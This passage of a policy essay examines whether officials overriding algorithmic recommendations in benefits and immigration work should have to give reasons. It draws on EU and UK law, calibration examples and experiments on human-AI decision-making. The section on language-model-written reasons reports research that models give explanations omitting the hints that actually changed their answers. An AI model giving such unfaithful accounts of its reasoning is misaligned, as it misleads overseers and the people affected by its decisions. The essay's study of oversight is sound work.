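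Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Such a log may show only that an official clicked "accept". Article 86 comes closer to requiring reasons for following a system. It gives people affected by certain decisions based on a system's output a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. An agency can't satisfy that right with records of overrides alone.

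Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the EU adopted that year, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as migration and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The articles don't bind the Home Office, because the UK is outside the EU.

European courts applying older data protection law have already examined more than whether a human reviewer was present. Privacy International cites a 2023 case in which Uber argued that its staff investigated signs of fraud by drivers before the company acted. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal called this review little more than a "symbolic act". Staff had not examined all the relevant information, drivers had no chance to give their side, and Uber had not shown that the reviewers were qualified. In a case about the credit agency SCHUFA,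 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a low score leads a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. These rulings don't bind British courts, but they show what a regulator could examine besides the form.

In Britain, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, have governed solely automated decisions since February 2026. Article 22A defines these as decisions with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". When such a decision significantly affects someone, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell that person, hear their arguments, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. Article 22B adds restrictions for sensitive information such as health data, and IPIC uses markers of health and vulnerability. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations about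 what counts as meaningful involvement, so the government could settle part of the dispute over its own tools.

The ICO prepared new guidance on these articles in 2026, and the American privacy group EPIC (2026) commented on a draft in June. The regulator's earlier guidance on AI advises organisations to analyse how often and why reviewers accept the system's output, as well as why they reject it. It warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they really assessed the cases. An agency that asks for reasons only when staff disagree is within the law, but it will have little evidence to give a regulator who asks about the cases in which they agreed.

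## Which overrides should need a reason, and in what form?

Most of the rules above ask for a reason whenever an official overrides the system. An agency could instead ask only when the system is confident, because a system that is right 95% of the time leaves few errors for an override to correct. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which regulates the EU's own institutions, recommends something similar. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a formal tie-breaker for disagreements between a person and a "high-confidence" system, with senior managers deciding if necessary.

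### When 95% means 80%

A confidence threshold works only if recommendations stated at 95% confidence are right equally often for every group of people. Suppose a benefits office requires a reason for overriding any recommendation that the system states at 95% confidence. In a year the system makes 10,000 of these recommendations and 9,500 are right, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But it is right for 7,900 of 8,000 employees (about 99%) and only 1,600 of 2,000 self-employed claimants (80%), because it handles their irregular incomes badly.

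As in the earlier example, officials suspect a problem with 60% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones. The form makes them drop half of their correct overrides and half of their mistaken ones.

| Claimants | Wrong recommendations | Good overrides, no form | Bad overrides, no form | Right decisions, no form | Right decisions, with form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 employees | 100 | 60 | 790 | 7,170 | 7,535 |
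| 2,000 self-employed | 400 | 240 | 160 | 1,680 | 1,640 |
| All 10,000 | 500 | 300 | 950 | 8,850 | 9,175 |

The form adds 325 right decisions overall, so the office would probably call it a success. Yet self-employed claimants get 40 more wrong decisions than before, because most overrides in their cases were corrections. Officials also want to override 20% of recommendations for self-employed claimants, against about 11% for employees, so they face the paperwork almost twice as often for the group that most needs overrides.

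If the office corrected the scores, recommendations for self-employed claimants would have a score of 80%, below the threshold. Officials could then override them without a form, and the total would rise to 9,215.

To check calibration, the office should sort past cases by stated confidence and compare the confidence in each band with the share of recommendations that were right. It should do this separately for each type of claimant, and repeat it every few months and after every software update. About 100 cases are enough to tell 80% accuracy from 95%, but telling 92% from 95% takes several hundred. The test of whether a recommendation was right must be independent of the officials, because if acceptance counts as proof, rubber-stamping will make the system look well calibrated. For refused claims that nobody appeals, reviewers should judge a sample of files without seeing the recommendation.

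Staff might learn on their own to discount an overconfident system. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's answers and stated confidence, and asked whether each answer was right. Among people whose AI overstated its confidence, accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. But they found out after every round whether they had judged correctly, whereas a benefits official may wait months for an appeal and hear nothing about most claims. She would also have to learn a separate correction for each type of claimant. Some patterns are hard to learn even with instant feedback, and when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants were still right at most 60% of the time in the last 20 rounds.

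### Where a person's judgement helps

Even with accurate confidence scores, an agency needs to know the confidence level above which overrides do more harm than good. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured this with a fact-checking task in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised January 2026). In the task, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw the probability that it was true according to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that had no internet access in the experiment. Participants could search the web themselves and earned 35 cents for each right answer.

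GPT-4o's raw scores first needed correcting, so the researchers sorted them into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true. An agency with enough past cases could do the same for each type of claimant, although separate scores may be unlawful if the groups differ by, say, ethnicity.

The researchers used the answers to draw a curve showing how often people judge a statement correctly at each probability they might see. They call the curve a sufficient statistic because, under their assumptions, a designer needs to know nothing else about how people respond. If the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, following it gives the right answer 80% of the time. The designer should let the AI decide such cases if people who see that figure are right less often than that, and leave them to people if they are right more often. The curve was roughly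 bowl-shaped, which implies that people do at least as well with the exact probability as with a vaguer one. The main assumption is that people respond only to the probability, not to how the designer words it or which other cases they receive.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Average in this band | Accuracy if everyone follows the AI | Predicted accuracy of people who see the average |
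|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 40% to 68% | 57% | 57% | 64% |
| Above 68% | 81% | 81% | 79% |

People helped most when the AI was unsure. They did worse than the AI when the probability it gave was below 33% or above 69%, so the best policy was to let the AI decide those cases and let people decide the rest. In a second experiment, 74.9% of decisions under that policy were correct. People who decided every case were correct 72.3% of the time with the AI's help and 68.9% without it. The AI alone would have been correct 73.3% of the time.

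Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harmful overrides almost entirely to people's excessive faith in their own information rather than distrust of the AI. Of the statements that participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. In the price model, this is overconfidence, which supports adding friction only to overrides of confident recommendations. But a form that stopped people from overriding any confident assessment would raise accuracy by only 2.6 points. A form that stopped only the bad overrides could do little better, since the best formula for combining people's probabilities with the AI's reached 75.3% accuracy. Where the law allows automation, automating the confident cases achieves nearly all of this gain without a form.

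The cut-offs of 33% and 69% won't suit other work. GPT-4o is an old model, and ordinary web users could probably improve on a newer one in fewer cases. An agency would have to draw its own curve from cases with known answers. But it could keep the display simple, because showing people one of only three probabilities worked as well as showing the exact figure.

Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure. Confident mistakes therefore get the least scrutiny, and requiring a reason only for overrides does not change that.

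### A menu, a text box or a narrower question

Either a menu or a text box can work. Forecasters in Goodwin's study improved when they had to pick a reason from a list, and doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics when they had to type one that colleagues could read. None of the trials described earlier compared the two formats by randomly assigning people to one or the other.

The reasons people write suggest that the question should be narrower than "why?". The students in *Think Before You Accept* most often defended a flawed suggestion with a vague remark such as "it's reasonable". Some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary". One suggestion cited an invented theory, but only 14 students who rejected it mentioned a factual problem. Another 18 were right to reject it but didn't notice that the theory didn't exist, and objected only that it contradicted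 their argument or had nothing to do with it. The researchers recommend prompts that tell people what to check.

An official overriding the system could choose from a short menu of reasons: the record is wrong, it lacks an important fact, or the policy doesn't fit the case. She could then use a text box to enter the fact and where to find it. Programmers could count the menu choices and use the comments to find broken rules, and a reviewer could verify the fact. Having to enter it might also make the official notice that the score already includes it. This design combines lessons from several studies, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

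### Before or after the recommendation

A number influences people more when they see it before the facts. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people read some background and then made an estimate. When they saw a high or low number before the background, their estimates were, on average, about half the way from that number to the true value. When they saw it after the background, their estimates were about two thirds of the way. An agency can apply this finding without requiring a form, by showing officials the file before the recommendation.

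A stronger version has officials record their own judgement and reason before they see the recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined how pathology experts combined their own earlier estimate with an AI's advice. In their final answers, the experts gave their own estimate a weight of 0.57 and the advice 0.41. Under time pressure the weights were 0.50 and 0.48, so a rushed official may lose much of the benefit of judging first.

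Having people decide before they see the system's advice doesn't always improve decisions, because they can then give good advice too little weight, as Lim and O'Connor's forecasters did. Writing down a judgment first suits work in which staff have information the system lacks, such as how a caller to a child-protection hotline sounded. It suits bail decisions less, since most judges did worse than the score.

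Having staff decide before they see the algorithm's output takes time in every case, not only when they disagree with it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, suggests doing this for only some cases, so that the organisation can compare the staff's decisions with the algorithm's output. The authority had issued its guidelines by the end of July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

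### A colleague, a supervisor or nobody

Colleagues are good readers for written override reasons when the profession agrees on the right answer, as it does about antibiotics for colds. But if colleagues share a bad habit, an official who writes for them has an incentive to keep that habit.

A supervisor can refuse a poor override, though American probation supervisors approved many that made predictions worse. Supervision can also make staff afraid to make good overrides. The Dutch Data Protection Authority cites research on Poland's job centres, where a trainer told staff not to correct the computer's categories "because the Ministry will check it" and they would have to explain themselves. That threat may help explain why counsellors rarely changed a category. The EDPS advises organisations to look for the cause of a failure in the whole process instead of looking for a scapegoat.

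If nobody will read the reasons, a short compulsory wait might work just as well without creating a misleading record. In most agencies, at least the people who maintain the system should read the reasons.

### Asking about some acceptances too

The obvious remedy for a one-sided requirement is to ask officials for reasons when they agree as well, and *Think Before You Accept* offers encouraging evidence for this. Students who had to justify both acceptances and rejections accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among students who only clicked. The students who gave reasons also accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81% among those who only clicked, but this difference could be due to chance. Extra clicks alone seemed to have no effect, as about a third of students accepted all eight suggestions whether they could do so with one click or had to decide on each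 separately.

Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time for the eight decisions was about five minutes with written reasons and two without, a difference of roughly 22 seconds per suggestion. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than in most offices. If only one in ten were flawed and the effect stayed the same, requiring reasons would add about 37 minutes per 100 suggestions and stop two or three more flawed ones, at around 15 minutes each. The effect may not stay the same, because people may become less alert when flaws are rare. Fifteen minutes is a short time to spend preventing a wrongful detention but a long time to spend preventing a misplaced comma.

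Asking about a random sample takes less time. Suppose an office decides 10,000 cases a year, officials override 500 recommendations, and each reason takes three minutes. Giving a reason for every override would then take 25 hours a year.

| When officials must give a reason | Reasons a year | Staff hours | Extra expected minutes for overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every override | 500 | 25 | 3 |
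| Every override and a random 10% of acceptances | 1,450 | 73 | 2.7 |
| A random 20% of all cases, whatever the decision | 2,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Every case | 10,000 | 500 | 0 |

Also asking for reasons for a tenth of acceptances takes another 48 hours but removes only a tenth of the imbalance in effort between overriding and accepting. It may still change behaviour if officials dislike the thought of being asked for a reason and having none. The question should appear after the official clicks "accept" but before the decision takes effect, so that she can't predict it and can still change her mind. An office that wants both kinds of decision to take equal effort should ask for reasons at the same rate for each, though it will then lack a reason for most overrides.

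The office also needs someone to check accepted cases, because a confident explanation won't reveal that an acceptance was wrong. EDPS gives auditing 10% of decision logs as an example, and wants the sample to include different outcomes. At ten minutes a file, checking 950 acceptances would take 158 hours. Checking 300 would take 50 hours and would measure the error rate to within about two percentage points if about 4% were wrong.

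For tools that select people for further action, as the Home Office's does, the Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests mixing in some people the algorithm didn't select. Officials then can't assume everyone on the list belongs there.

### Reasons written by a language model

People overriding a system can now have a language model write the reason. In *Think Before You Accept*, 46% of students said they had used AI while drafting their proposals before the experiment, mostly to improve their writing. Officials with a queue of cases have at least as strong a motive to use it.

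If a language model generates the reason in five seconds, giving one adds almost no friction, and the official doesn't have to think about the case. The generated reason can also look much better than "flight risk". *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), which deals with matching patients to clinical trials, warns that language models write fluently whether or not the facts support them. The model also has no access to the official's actual reason for disagreeing. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible account of a human decision is not evidence of what caused it. A claimant who appealed might then spend months contesting a reason the official never had.

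Models also give unreliable explanations of their own answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises experiments in which hints changed a model's answer but the model's explanation didn't mention them. If the model that made a recommendation also writes the reason for accepting it, the record will only repeat the model's opinion, with no evidence that a person checked it.

Readers may not catch the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when the predictions came with a neutral machine-written explanation, but their accuracy did not change significantly. Similarly, a supervisor might approve more overrides because the reasons read well. None of these studies examined override forms, so the size of the risk is unknown.

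Asking for a specific fact and its place in the file would help, because a reviewer can look it up. A supervisor could also ask officials to explain a few recent decisions aloud. Banning language models would be hard to enforce, and they can legitimately be used to check whether the file contains the fact an official cites.

### Measuring whether the requirement works

An agency should start by counting how often officials follow a right recommendation, override a right one, follow a wrong one, and override a wrong one. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) did this in an experiment where an AI that was right 75% of the time presented its advice in several ways. The table compares two of these presentations, and the other figures are calculated from the counts.

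| Share of all decisions, unless stated | One presentation | Another presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a right recommendation | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Overrode a right recommendation | 24.2% | 17.0% |
| Followed a wrong recommendation | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Overrode a wrong recommendation | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| Override rate | 35.1% | 25.9% |
| Override accuracy (share of overrides) | 31% | 34% |
| Right decisions | 61.7% | 66.9% |

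With the second presentation, people overrode the system less often and made more correct decisions. They accepted slightly more wrong recommendations, but that increase could be due to chance. An agency should also break down the results by type of case, or it could repeat the benefits office's mistake with self-employed claimants.

The agency can compare officials by assigning cases at random, or by giving everyone the same 20 files and seeing how far their decisions differ. It should also count the minutes spent on every case, including a supervisor's time and any later work that the decision creates.

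Planted errors can show directly how many wrong recommendations staff accept. The Dutch Data Protection Authority compares this to mystery shopping. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, would allow deliberate errors only in test environments, since they could cause real mistakes in live use. This caution is sensible for decisions about detention or medication, but staff who know they are in a test will probably check more carefully than usual.

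The agency should then switch the requirement on and off at random, team by team, for several months at a time. It should switch whole teams together because colleagues talk, and leave the first weeks after each switch out of the analysis while habits adjust. Some teams should instead get a compulsory wait as long as the form takes to fill in, to separate the effect of writing a reason from the effect of the delay.

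Such a trial needs about 430 cases with the form and 430 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the override rate from 10% to 5%. To have the same chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 90% to 92%, it needs about 3,200 of each, and the right answer must be known for every case. Both numbers should be higher in practice because decisions by the same official tend to be similar. A small pilot could therefore easily show that overrides fell without showing whether decisions improved.
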